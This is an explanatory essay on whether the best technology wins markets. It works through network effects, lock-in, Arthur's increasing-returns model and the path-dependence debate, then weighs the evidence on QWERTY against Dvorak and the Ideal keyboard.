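# Whether technically superior technologies win markets

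## What does it mean for a technology to be the best, and to win?

In many technology markets, the product with the largest share is not the one that engineers or reviewers rate highest. Economists and marketing researchers have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens and why. The popular view is that it happens often. Cosma Shalizi put it bluntly in the notebook entry *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), writing that people bought copies of the IBM personal computer because everyone else had one. The entry's answer to whether everyone else had one because it was superior was "Manifestly no." Professional economists have made the claim more carefully. *Does Quality Win?*, by the marketing researchers Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), collected several such statements, including a 1994 warning by Besen and Farrell that an inferior product may defeat a superior one "if it is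 widely expected to do so." MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products* called the belief conventional wisdom, in an article about research that pointed the other way.

To test whether the best technology wins, we have to define "best" and "win", and each can be defined in more than one way. The phone with the fastest processor may be a poor choice for someone who wants the battery to last three days, and the company that sells the most phones may earn less from them than a smaller rival.

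### Best at what, and for whom

Technical performance is how well a product does on an engineering measure, such as a processor's speed or a screen's resolution. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Quality Framework*, a Cambridge summary of work by the management scholar David Garvin, notes that brands can usually be ranked objectively on a single aspect of performance, such as a car's acceleration. An overall ranking is harder because it includes benefits that some customers don't need.

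Experts who produce overall rankings have to decide how much each attribute counts. In 1973 a student working under the economist Scott Maynes scored ten sofa beds on sale in Minneapolis, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the score for the sofa bed itself, looks counted for half and comfort as a bed for 5 percent. Maynes (1976), in *The Concept and Measurement of Product Quality*, defined quality as a "subjectively weighted average of characteristics". The weights are subjective because they depend on the buyer, and a family with overnight guests every weekend would choose different ones and might well rank a different sofa bed first.

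Price complicates the ranking further. The best sofa bed in the Minneapolis sample scored 0.98 and cost $399 on sale. Another scored only 0.68 but cost $269, which made it narrowly the cheapest per unit of quality. Maynes did not think either figure determined what a shopper should buy. Only the buyer can judge whether the extra quality is worth the extra money. But a well-informed buyer would not pay $702, the regular price of a third model that also scored 0.68.

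That leaves usefulness, which is what a product is worth to a given buyer for a given job after counting price, effort and compatibility. People who disagree about whether the better product lost often use different notions of quality without noticing. *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?* (Garvin, 1984) identifies five approaches to defining quality in the academic literature, including ones based on the product, the user and value for money.

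### Adding up what a buyer gets

A simple formula makes usefulness concrete:

*net value = benefit for the job + network benefit − price − cost of learning and switching*

All four terms are in the same units, which can be thought of as money. The benefit for the job is the most the buyer would pay for what the product does on its own. The network benefit is the value added by other people using the product. In an invented example, a buyer is choosing between products A and B, and already owns B's predecessor and knows how to use it.

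| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit for the job | 100 | 80 |
| Network benefit | 5 | 15 |
| Price | −60 | −40 |
| Cost of learning and switching | −15 | 0 |
| Net value | 30 | 55 |

A is the better tool, but this buyer should still choose B. A's extra performance and extra price cancel out at 20 units each, so B's 25-unit advantage comes from the network (10) and switching (15). With everything else unchanged, A's benefit would have to rise from 100 to 125 for the two to be equally good choices. A professional who gets a benefit of 130 from A because of its extra precision, and still only 80 from B, would rationally buy A, for a net benefit of 60 rather than 55.

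The first three terms come from a standard economic model. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, wrote a buyer's surplus from a brand as *r* + *v*(*y*) − *p*, where *r* is the buyer's basic willingness to pay, *v*(*y*) is the value of a network that the buyer expects to have *y* users, and *p* is the price. Each buyer picks the brand with the largest surplus, or buys nothing if every surplus is negative. The function *v* rises with the number of users but flattens out, so the millionth user adds less than the hundredth. The model uses expected users because people have to buy before they know how large the network will be. Gandal, in a 2002 survey for the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, gave a similar form in which the network term is the number of users raised to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, a hundred times as many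 users make the network benefit only ten times as large.

### What other people's choices add

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when users gain from one another's presence, as with the telephone, which is worth little to someone with nobody to call. It is indirect when it works through a related market. For example, a games console with many owners attracts more games, which gives each owner more to play. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) gives a stricter test for doubtful cases: one person's adoption must both benefit existing users and increase other people's incentive to join.

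The games are a complementary product, meaning one that makes another product worth having. Katz and Shapiro (1994), in *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, studied markets in which people use compatible components together. A camera body and a lens, for example, can't take a photograph without each other, so a bench test of two camera bodies compares only part of what the photographer is buying.

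Switching costs are the money, time and risk of moving from one product to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gave the example of closing an account at one bank and opening one at another. Customers face a switching cost whenever they have made an investment specific to their current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Shalizi also counted the loss of the old network as a switching cost. That is reasonable in conversation, but in the formula above it would count that loss twice, since the second term already includes the difference between the two networks.

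A standard is a shared specification that lets separately made things work together, such as railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The economic history article *Path Dependence* reports that new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured a different one. Standards also determine whose users count towards the network benefit. In 1985 Katz and Shapiro gave the example of stereo record players. Every brand played the same records, so a buyer had no reason to care how many people owned any particular brand. Buyers would have had to care if each brand had needed its own records.

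Lock-in is a state in which users stay with a technology because none of them gains by leaving while the others remain. *Moving Targets* (Brown and Morgan, 2009) describes a small game that fits the case of two friends who use the same messaging app. Each person gets a payoff of 2 if both use the low-quality platform and 4 if both use the high-quality one. A person alone on the high-quality platform gets 1, and a person alone on the low-quality one gets 0. If the friends start on the worse app, each would double their payoff by moving together, but whoever moves first drops from 2 to 1.

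They would also be locked in if they started on the better app, because anyone who left alone would fall from 4 to nothing. So evidence of lock-in does not show that people are stuck with something bad. Drivers in any country, for example, are thoroughly locked in to one side of the road, but it matters very little which side.

### What counts as winning

The market leader is the product with the largest share, but share can be measured in several ways, so two competing companies can both truthfully say they have won. Suppose one company sells 60 million phones a year at $200 and another sells 30 million at $700. The first leads in units, and the second leads in revenue, with $21 billion against $12 billion. If the cheap phones last two years and the expensive ones five, then in a steady market 120 million people use the cheap phone and 150 million use the expensive one, so the second company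 also leads in users. If owners of the cheap phone use it for four hours a day and owners of the expensive one for three, the first company leads in total use, with 480 million hours a day against 450 million.

Whether a product wins also depends on how the market is defined. When Maynes presented the sofa beds at a conference, several discussants doubted that the $702 model belonged in the comparison. A luxury product that loses badly to the whole field may rank first among the products its buyers seriously consider.

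In marketing research, Tellis and colleagues call a market efficient if the best-quality brand, after adjusting for price, ends up with the largest market share. Economists usually call a market efficient if it makes the combined gain of buyers and sellers as large as possible. Tellis and colleagues connect the two definitions by assuming that buyers who pay more for a better product do so because it leaves them better off, and that the better product earns its maker at least as large a margin.

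The two tests can disagree, as the invented products show. Benefit less price is 40 for both A and B. If A's price fell by one unit, A would be the better brand after adjusting for price, and a market led by B would fail the marketing test. Yet the buyer in the example would still get only 31 from A and 55 from B. *Both Network Effects and Quality Are Important* (Rossi, 2009) describes the economists' test, which compares the outcome with what a planner who maximised total welfare could achieve. Suppose that every user is like this one and that prices reflect what the products cost to make. If the planner moved everybody to A at once, A's network benefit would rise to 15 and its net value to 41, still well short of 55, so the market passes. If the users were all beginners with nothing to unlearn, the planner would get 56 from A and 55 from B, and the same market would narrowly fail. Much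 of the dispute over real cases is about how large the switching costs are and how many people face them.

### How "the worse product won" can mislead

The claim that a better technology lost sometimes rests on the wrong measure of quality. People can easily pick the measure on which the loser was ahead, especially if engineers care about it and can state it as a number. For instance, one video recorder may have the better picture while another records for longer. Averaging expert reviews reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *A Broader Perspective of Network Effects*, Reibstein (2009) asked whether Tellis and colleagues would have got the same results if they had measured quality as customers perceive it rather than as experts rate it.

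Someone who calls a technology the best may also have the wrong buyer in mind. Maynes observed that if two consumers assess quality differently, one can reasonably prefer the first product and the other the second at the same price. A new keyboard layout may be worth learning for a beginner but not for a trained typist. The person who chooses a technology may not be the person who uses it, and each has different things to consider. Farrell and Klemperer note that the memory manufacturer, the computer maker, the end user or the user's employer may choose the memory technology in a personal computer.

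Whether the best technology won also depends on the date of the comparison. Farrell and Klemperer ask separately whether the winner was the best choice when the market settled on it and whether switching would be worthwhile now. The answers can differ because a better alternative may arrive after everyone has bought. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that a choice people come to regret is not inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time. On their account, a market fails only when people pass up a better option that was both known and achievable. This standard is demanding, and it excludes many bad outcomes that result from luck. But without some such condition, every old technology would count as a mistake as soon as someone invented a better one.

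A product can also become the best only after it has won. In a second version of their game, Brown and Morgan let the winner of the first round invest its profits in quality. If the low-quality platform wins that round, it improves by 3 units, and two people who share it now get 5 each, compared with 4 on the platform that used to be better. A researcher who compared quality with market share only in the second round would find the best product in the lead.

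## How could a worse technology take a whole market?

The messaging-app game did not explain how the two friends came to start on one app or the other. The economist Brian Arthur modelled that earlier stage, when nobody has bought anything yet and buyers arrive one at a time. In his model, each buyer makes the best choice available at the time, yet a technology can take the whole market even when its rival would have been worth more to buyers in total. Arthur first described the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected it over six years. The *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

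### A race between two technologies

Technologies A and B compete to replace something obsolete. Buyers come to the market when their old machines wear out, so they can't wait, and each buys one new machine and keeps it. Half the buyers, whom Arthur called type R, would choose A if nobody had bought either technology. The other half, type S, would choose B. Both types get more from a technology if more people bought it before them. Arthur was thinking mainly of how experience with early machines helps engineers improve later ones, as happened with supersonic aircraft.

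If *m* people have already bought A and *n* have bought B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aᵣ + r·m | bᵣ + r·n |
| S buyer | aₛ + s·m | bₛ + s·n |

Here aᵣ is larger than bᵣ, and bₛ is larger than aₛ. The positive numbers r and s are what each earlier purchase adds.

An S buyer will give up B and choose A if aₛ + s·m is greater than bₛ + s·n. Rearranging gives the first threshold:

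*m − n > (bₛ − aₛ) / s*

In the same way, an R buyer will give up A and choose B if

*n − m > (aᵣ − bᵣ) / r*

Each threshold is the strength of the buyer's own preference divided by the value each earlier purchase adds. Only the lead in sales matters, not the total.

While A's lead is between the two thresholds, all buyers follow their own taste. An R buyer raises the lead by one and an S buyer lowers it by one. Arthur imagined an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which the old machines will wear out. To that observer, each step is equally likely to be up or down, so the lead follows a random walk. Once the lead passes a threshold, called an absorbing barrier, both types buy the same technology. Every sale then pushes the lead further past the threshold, so it never comes back. A fair random walk between two fixed barriers is certain to hit one eventually, so one technology's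 share must rise towards 100 percent, but the payoffs don't determine which one.

If popularity instead makes a technology less attractive, two competing technologies end up with half the market each. Arthur's example was hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Buyers then switch towards whichever technology is behind, so the lead stays small.

### How often the worse one wins

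Suppose that, before counting earlier purchases, an R buyer gets 30 from A and 15 from B, while an S buyer gets 20 from A and 25 from B. Each earlier purchase adds 2 for everyone. A is better by the economists' test of total gain, because the average buyer would get 25 if everyone bought A and 20 if everyone bought B, plus the same benefit from earlier purchases in either case.

S buyers switch to A when its lead exceeds 5/2, so A must be at least 3 buyers ahead. R buyers switch to B when its lead exceeds 15/2, so B must be at least 8 buyers ahead. A's lead therefore starts at 0 and rises and falls until it reaches +3 or −8.

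Because the steps are fair, the average lead across all possible histories stays at 0. If *p* is the chance of finishing at +3, then 3*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 8/11, or 73 percent. (With barriers at +*h* and −*k*, the same reasoning gives *p* = *k*/(*h* + *k*).) The worse technology takes the whole market the other 27 percent of the time.

The race is also short, lasting 24 buyers on average, which is the product of the two distances (3 × 8). There is a one in eight chance that the first three buyers are all of type R. That would end the race, because an S buyer who came fourth would get 26 from A and only 25 from B. Every later buyer would also choose A, even if there were millions of them.

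Weaker feedback would not help A much. If each earlier purchase added only 0.4, the barriers would be at +13 and −38, and A's chance of winning would rise only to 75 percent, although the race would take 494 buyers on average.

The mix of buyers matters much more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for unequal numbers of the two types. If the benefit per purchase is 2, as before, and 60 percent of buyers are of type S, B wins 71 percent of the time, even though A is still better on average, by 24 to 21. The R buyers care three times as much about getting their favourite as the S buyers do, but each purchase by either type moves the lead by only one.

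### When all the buyers are alike

Arthur's 1989 paper also has an example with only one kind of buyer. Liebowitz and Margolis reproduced its payoffs in a 1998 encyclopedia entry on law and economics, also called *Path Dependence*:

| Earlier buyers of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
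| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 70 | 17 | 25 |
| 80 | 18 | 28 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

A is worth 10 to the first buyer and B is worth 4, so the first buyer chooses A. B still has no users, so it is still worth 4 to the second buyer, who also chooses A, as does every later buyer. After a hundred sales, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 if those hundred people had bought it instead, but it is still worth 4, so it would take a subsidy of more than 16 to get a single buyer to choose it. Luck plays no part, since the result is the same in whatever order buyers arrive.

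How bad this is depends on how the table is read, and Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out two ways to read it. In one, everyone's payoff keeps rising as others join, as with a telephone network. B is then better for everyone if more than thirty people will eventually buy. In the other, which Arthur told them was the intended one, buyers keep the payoff they had when they bought. Early buyers of B would never recover what they gave up, so B needs a larger market before its total payoff exceeds A's. If buyers are counted in blocks of ten, the totals are equal at seventy buyers, with 910 from either technology. (Liebowitz and Margolis put the crossing at fifty, which doesn't match the table.) With a hundred buyers, the total is 1,750 for B and 1,450 for A.

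They also objected that the example works only because B improves three times as fast as A. They thought network effects would probably benefit two rival technologies about equally, so the one that was better at first would stay better. This criticism of the table is fair, but it doesn't apply to the model with two kinds of buyer. In the 27 percent case above, A and B gain equally from each purchase, and the worse one can win because the buyers disagree.

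### Winning because people expect it

Arthur's buyers look only at past sales, whereas buyers in Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model choose based on how many users they expect each brand to have. In equilibrium, those expectations must be correct.

More than one expectation can pass that test. Suppose two products cost the same, one is worth 30 on its own and the other 25, and whichever takes the market gives its users a network benefit of 20. If everyone expects the better product to win, it offers 50 and its rival offers 25. If everyone expects the worse product to win, it offers 45 and the better one offers 30, so everyone buys the worse product and the forecast comes true. This can happen whenever the network benefit is larger than the difference in quality, which here is 5. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the economic historian Paul David used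 this idea in 1985 to suggest that expectations could have turned one typewriter keyboard's small early lead into a permanent standard.

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied when the users of an old technology will move together to a better one. If they choose in turn, and all of them know that everyone wants the whole group to move, they will all move. The last user will move if all the others have, so the second-to-last can move safely, and the same reasoning works back to the first.

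The reasoning fails if people are unsure what the others want. Each of the two friends on the worse messaging app gets 2 if both stay. Whoever moves first gets 4 if the other follows and 1 otherwise, so moving is worth the risk only if the chance of being followed is above one in three. They may each wait for the other to move first, even if both would gladly follow.

Arthur found in a 1989 paper that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. Liebowitz and Margolis thought foresight would prevent it. If the buyers in Arthur's table know all the figures and that a hundred people are coming, they can see that B will be better and buy it from the start. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people showed the same foresight in the 1980s when they bought CD players instead of record players.

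This works if payoffs keep rising after purchase and people trust one another to choose B. Farrell and Saloner's reasoning gives them grounds for that trust when they choose in turn. But if they all choose at once and expect A to win, it is sensible to buy A, even for someone who knows all the payoffs in the table. And if payoffs are fixed at purchase, as Arthur intended, the first buyer gets 10 from A or 4 from B whatever happens afterwards.

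### The conditions the result needs

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to a reprint of Arthur's 1989 paper, Page credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Arthur's own result also holds only if buyers can't wait or make agreements with one another, nobody owns the technologies, and the benefit of earlier purchases keeps growing until it outweighs people's own preferences.

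The last condition matters in the worked case because S buyers prefer B by 5. If earlier purchases could never add more than 4 in total, nobody would switch and the two technologies would share the market. Arthur acknowledged in 1983 that technologies can coexist if the gains from learning run out. Katz and Shapiro's network benefit also flattens out, so a market with a network effect does not have to end up with a single winner.

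Payoffs in the table rise with every sale, so Liebowitz and Margolis asked why anyone would buy early if they could get more by waiting. Arthur avoided the problem by assuming that people buy when their old machines wear out. If people can put off buying, someone has to give the first buyers a reason to buy, most obviously a company that owns the technology.

Their strongest objection is about ownership. A firm that owned B, and knew how good it would become, could pay early buyers to choose it and charge later ones more. In Arthur's table, with payoffs fixed at purchase, the first ten buyers would need 6 each to give up A, the next ten would need 3 each, and the ten after that would be indifferent. B's owner could therefore win thirty customers for 90 units, plus a token payment to break the tie, and later buyers would then choose B without being paid. The next seventy buyers would together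 get 840 more from B than from A, which would still have no users, and the owner could keep part of that as profit.

A's owner could offer subsidies too. Liebowitz and Margolis compared the two owners to landowners at rival sites who offer cheap leases to the first firms to arrive. The owner of the better site can afford to lose more at first because it will collect more later. They calculated that A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 and B's owner up to 2,090. The second figure should be 1,750, because they counted eleven blocks of buyers instead of ten, but B's owner can still outbid A's.

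In the case with two kinds of buyer, A's owner could secure the market for just over 9 units at most, by paying the first three buyers 5, 3 and 1 if all three were of type S. B's owner might have to pay 64. But if only B had an owner, 64 units would be a very low price for a market of millions, and the worse technology would win. Katz and Shapiro had found much the same in a 1986 paper, *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, where a technology with a sponsor can beat a better one without. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better later has the advantage.

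Ownership protects buyers when the better technology has an owner with enough money and foresight, and a way to charge later customers. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that if nobody owns it, the buyers could agree among themselves to adopt it. That is realistic for a few large firms but much less so for thousands of strangers, some of whom don't yet know they will want the product.

### Which mistakes could people have avoided?

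Liebowitz and Margolis complained that economists used one term, path dependence, for three different claims. In what they called first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and does no harm. For example, someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may keep doing so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people end up with the worse option even though someone knew of a better one, and reaching it was feasible and worth the full cost.

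Only the third degree is an avoidable error, so only it meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test for a market failure. The choice of A in Arthur's table would qualify if somebody knew B's figures and failed to act on them. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two degrees are common, but they accused other writers of using that fact to make the third seem plausible.

Some claims are hard to place in any of the three. Arthur suggested in 1983 that petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead and large producers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Steam might have turned out better with equal development, though Arthur advised caution about such engineering claims. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that nobody can refute a similar argument about electric cars, because nobody knows what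 engineers would have learned from a century of work on them. For the same reason, nobody can show that petrol was the right choice.

David answered the critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000). He defines a process as path dependent if the long-run distribution of its outcomes depends on its own history. The definition doesn't mention efficiency, so Arthur's race between A and B is path dependent whichever one wins. "Lock-in" means only that the market has reached a stable state that it won't leave without an outside shock. David objected to the three degrees as a classification because they sort outcomes by how good they are and don't separate path-dependent processes from other kinds.

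David also thought the third degree was so narrow that almost no cases would fit it. If everyone knows they would gain from a change, even after paying all the costs of organising it, rational people will already have made the change. Suppose a bad standard costs its users 100 and replacing it would cost 120. They are right to keep it, but earlier events have still left them 100 worse off, and that loss might have been cheap to prevent.

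Liebowitz and Margolis's definition does allow for opportunities missed in the past, provided that people knew about them at the time. The remaining dispute is over losses that nobody foresaw but that more patience or research might have prevented. David thought such losses were typical of new technologies, because pioneers rarely foresee the complementary products that others will build around their work. He proposed keeping options open for longer and paying for better information before the market settles on one technology, rather than having governments pick winners. Delay also leaves people without a useful standard in the meantime, and David accepted that someone would have to weigh that harm against the benefits of waiting.

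The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a serious and correctable mistake is a profit opportunity, so someone will probably correct it, and that nobody had convincingly documented an exception. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David called this kind of argument circular, since it holds that markets can't fail because markets would fix any failure. He asked why the sceptics should not have to show that the losses are small.

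The charge of circularity is fair if someone uses the argument to dismiss a case without examining it. But Liebowitz and Margolis named specific remedies, such as subsidies from owners and agreements among buyers, and a historian can check whether those were available.

David set out what else a historian should look for. Several paths must have been open at some moment, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have drifted back to a common one. The people who chose among them must also have given little weight to the consequences that matter to us now. That is enough to establish path dependence. To show that the market probably failed as well, the historian must find that the same feedback that stabilized the paths also kept prices from guiding people to the better one.

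## Did worse technologies really win? The keyboard, the video recorder and the nuclear reactor

People who argue that markets pick worse technologies often cite the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS video recorder and the light-water nuclear reactor. Each came to dominate its market over rivals that many people considered better. To judge these cases, we need to know whether the rivals were better, by what measure, and why they lost.

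### The case against QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), a six-page article, made the keyboard famous among economists. It traced the layout to a fault in an early typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent in 1867 on a machine in which each key swung a metal arm, the typebar, up against the underside of the paper. The typist couldn't see the printing without lifting the carriage. If a typebar stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter until the typist stopped to look.

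Sholes started from alphabetical order and spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce these clashes. The arms manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. David thought they moved R to the top row so that a salesman could impress customers by quickly typing the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from that row alone.

QWERTY's hold on the market was weak at first. The first QWERTY typewriter cost $125, the United States was in a depression, and by 1878 the venture was close to bankruptcy. At the start of the 1880s the country had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Meanwhile, inventors were finding ways to print without typebars. Two of the new machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, which had DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of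 English words. Yet by the mid-1890s American manufacturers were settling on QWERTY, just when better machinery was removing the need for it. Over the next decade even the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was first developed on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then led to lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter was of little use to an office without a typist who had memorised its keys. The second was economies of scale. Offices that bought QWERTY machines gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave more offices a reason to buy the machines, so the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread. The third was the difficulty of reversal. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could by then change their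 keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour, so that each draw makes that colour more likely next time. This resembles Arthur's race between two technologies, which David cited.

None of this shows that QWERTY was worse. David's main evidence for that was the performance of a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, developed with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. Its users held most of the world's speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. David concluded that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

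### Two trials with opposite results

If the Navy was right, employers were ignoring an extraordinary investment. In 1999 David quoted the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt the better keyboard. According to David's 1985 article, a firm has little reason to pay for a skill that its typists can take to another employer. That could explain why firms passed up a modest gain, but not why they passed up an investment that would pay for itself in ten days, because few typists leave that quickly.

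The simpler explanation is that the gain was much smaller. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors*, their article for a general audience in Reason, describes their long search for the Navy's report, which several major libraries did not have. They found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

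In the 1944 trial, the Navy retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words a minute, below the Navy's standard of competence, and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a rise of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by only 28 percent.

If the new layout caused the whole 75 percent improvement, a typist who had lost 83 hours to training would make them up in about 111 hours, or 14 eight-hour days. That is close to the Navy's claim. But slow typists who practise for 83 hours are likely to improve on any keyboard, so the result depends on the comparison with the QWERTY group.

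That comparison was poor. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak typists had scored well above average for dexterity, which suggests that they had plenty of room to improve, but the report gives no such scores for the QWERTY typists. It also measured the two groups' progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group, in which three people started with a net score of zero, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Without that averaging, the gain would have been above 50 percent. The Dvorak group would still have been ahead, but by much less, and the three scores of zero make the QWERTY figure not very reliable either way.

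Dvorak also had a conflict of interest. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the Navy experiment himself, as a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Dvorak also owned the keyboard's patent, and the Carnegie Commission for Education had paid at least $130,000 towards his earlier research.

In 1956, Strong ran the best-known trial on the other side, for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day. They needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill began training on their usual keyboard, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never repay its cost and advised the government to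 give its typists more practice on QWERTY.

This was a better experiment, because Strong matched the groups and tested the choice that an employer faced, but it involved only 20 people. The Dvorak typists had also practised for more than 100 hours before the second stage, while the QWERTY typists were just starting their practice and may have had easier gains ahead of them. All the typists had far more experience of QWERTY than of Dvorak, so the study doesn't imply that QWERTY would be faster in the end, although Liebowitz and Margolis thought it did. Strong also didn't test beginners, who have nothing to unlearn.

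Later retraining studies produced results closer to Strong's than to the Navy's. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours on Dvorak's layout than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had reached up to 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study had a comparison group that spent the same time practising QWERTY.

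### How much faster is Dvorak's layout?

A fair test of the layouts themselves would mean training beginners to expert level on one or the other, which would take months. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, instead simulated a skilled typist's hands and fingers on a computer. They ran the same text through several layouts and found Dvorak's 5.4 percent faster than QWERTY. On that estimate, text that takes an expert an hour to type on QWERTY would take about 57 minutes on Dvorak's layout.

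Other estimates are in the same range. In 1975 Robin Kinkead combined the measured time between keystrokes with the frequency of letter pairs in English, and estimated the advantage at 2.6 percent. Xerox researchers Stuart Card and Thomas Moran got 11 percent with a related method. Experiments with typists had found anything from no significant difference to a gain of 5 to 10 percent.

Dvorak's layout keeps 67 percent of the typing on the home row and divides the work almost equally between the hands, while QWERTY uses the top row most and gives the left hand 57 percent of the work. Dvorak's advantage is still small, because people type fastest when their hands alternate, and Norman and Fisher thought QWERTY encouraged this by spreading letters that often follow one another across the keyboard. Alternating lets one hand move into position while the other strikes a key. QWERTY beat every alphabetical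 layout they simulated by 2 to 9 percent.

If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who becomes 5 percent faster needs 2,000 hours of typing to earn them back, or about a year of full-time typing. At Kinkead's 2.6 percent, it takes almost two years. A young professional typist might still come out ahead, but an employer who expected that typist to leave would not pay for the course. David's argument about portable skills works here because the gain is modest. The gain matters much less to someone who writes a few emails a day or spends more time thinking than typing.

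Computers have since made it almost free to change the layout, but few people have done so. Liebowitz and Margolis saw this as further evidence for QWERTY. It is weak evidence, because the main obstacle was always having to relearn how to type, and a software setting doesn't change that.

### Was QWERTY a bad choice at the time?

Dvorak's keyboard arrived about forty years after the industry had settled on QWERTY, so no buyer in the 1890s could have chosen it. To show that the market made a mistake then, David needed a better layout that was already on sale. The obvious candidate is the Ideal keyboard, which David called more sensible than QWERTY because of the letters in its home row, but he reported no test of how fast people could type on it.

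The speed contests of the time don't settle the matter. Popular histories give great weight to one in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist alive, used a Remington to beat a hunt-and-peck typist on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common. McGurrin won one in New York that August at 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr reached 95.2. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard, and George McBride typed 129 blindfolded on the same make.

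These reports refute the story that QWERTY won because of one lucky contest. Liebowitz and Margolis also concluded that the other keyboards "just couldn't surpass QWERTY", but that is harder to accept because the highest speeds they quote came from a Caligraph. Manufacturers staged many of the contests as advertisements, and the tests differed, so the results can't rank the layouts. The results do show that several layouts were good enough to have become the standard, which is one of the things David needed to establish.

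Kay argued in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY was the best choice for its original purpose. The early Remingtons held their typebars in a circular basket, and two adjacent typebars were likely to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Kay confirmed by repeated trials on an 1896 Remington No. 7 that a single typebar between them was enough to prevent this. The basket had 44 typebars. Those for numbers and punctuation could separate some of the letters, but other letters had to be neighbours. To avoid jams, these had to be letters that rarely occur together in English, such as H and N. Both are common, but few words contain "hn" or "nh".

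Kay worked out which letters would have been neighbours if the same machine had used other layouts, and counted how often those pairs occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*:

| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

Dvorak's layout would have risked a jam about 32 times as often as QWERTY on the machine Remington was selling. The result also undermines the popular claim that Sholes designed QWERTY to slow typists down, because a layout that prevents jams lets people type faster.

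The European versions follow the same rule. Z sits between A and S in QWERTY's part of the basket, which would have caused trouble in Italian words like *piazza* and *grazie*. The affected pairs occur 3,375 times in Manzoni's novel *I Promessi Sposi*. The Italian layout swaps Z with W, a letter that Italian hardly uses, which reduces the number to 3. The French and German layouts make similar swaps, but Spanish-speaking countries adopted QWERTY unchanged, even though its pairs occur 1,330 times in a Spanish novel that Kay tested and the Italian layout's pairs only once. Kay tentatively suggests that American exporters thought the market too small to justify a special version.

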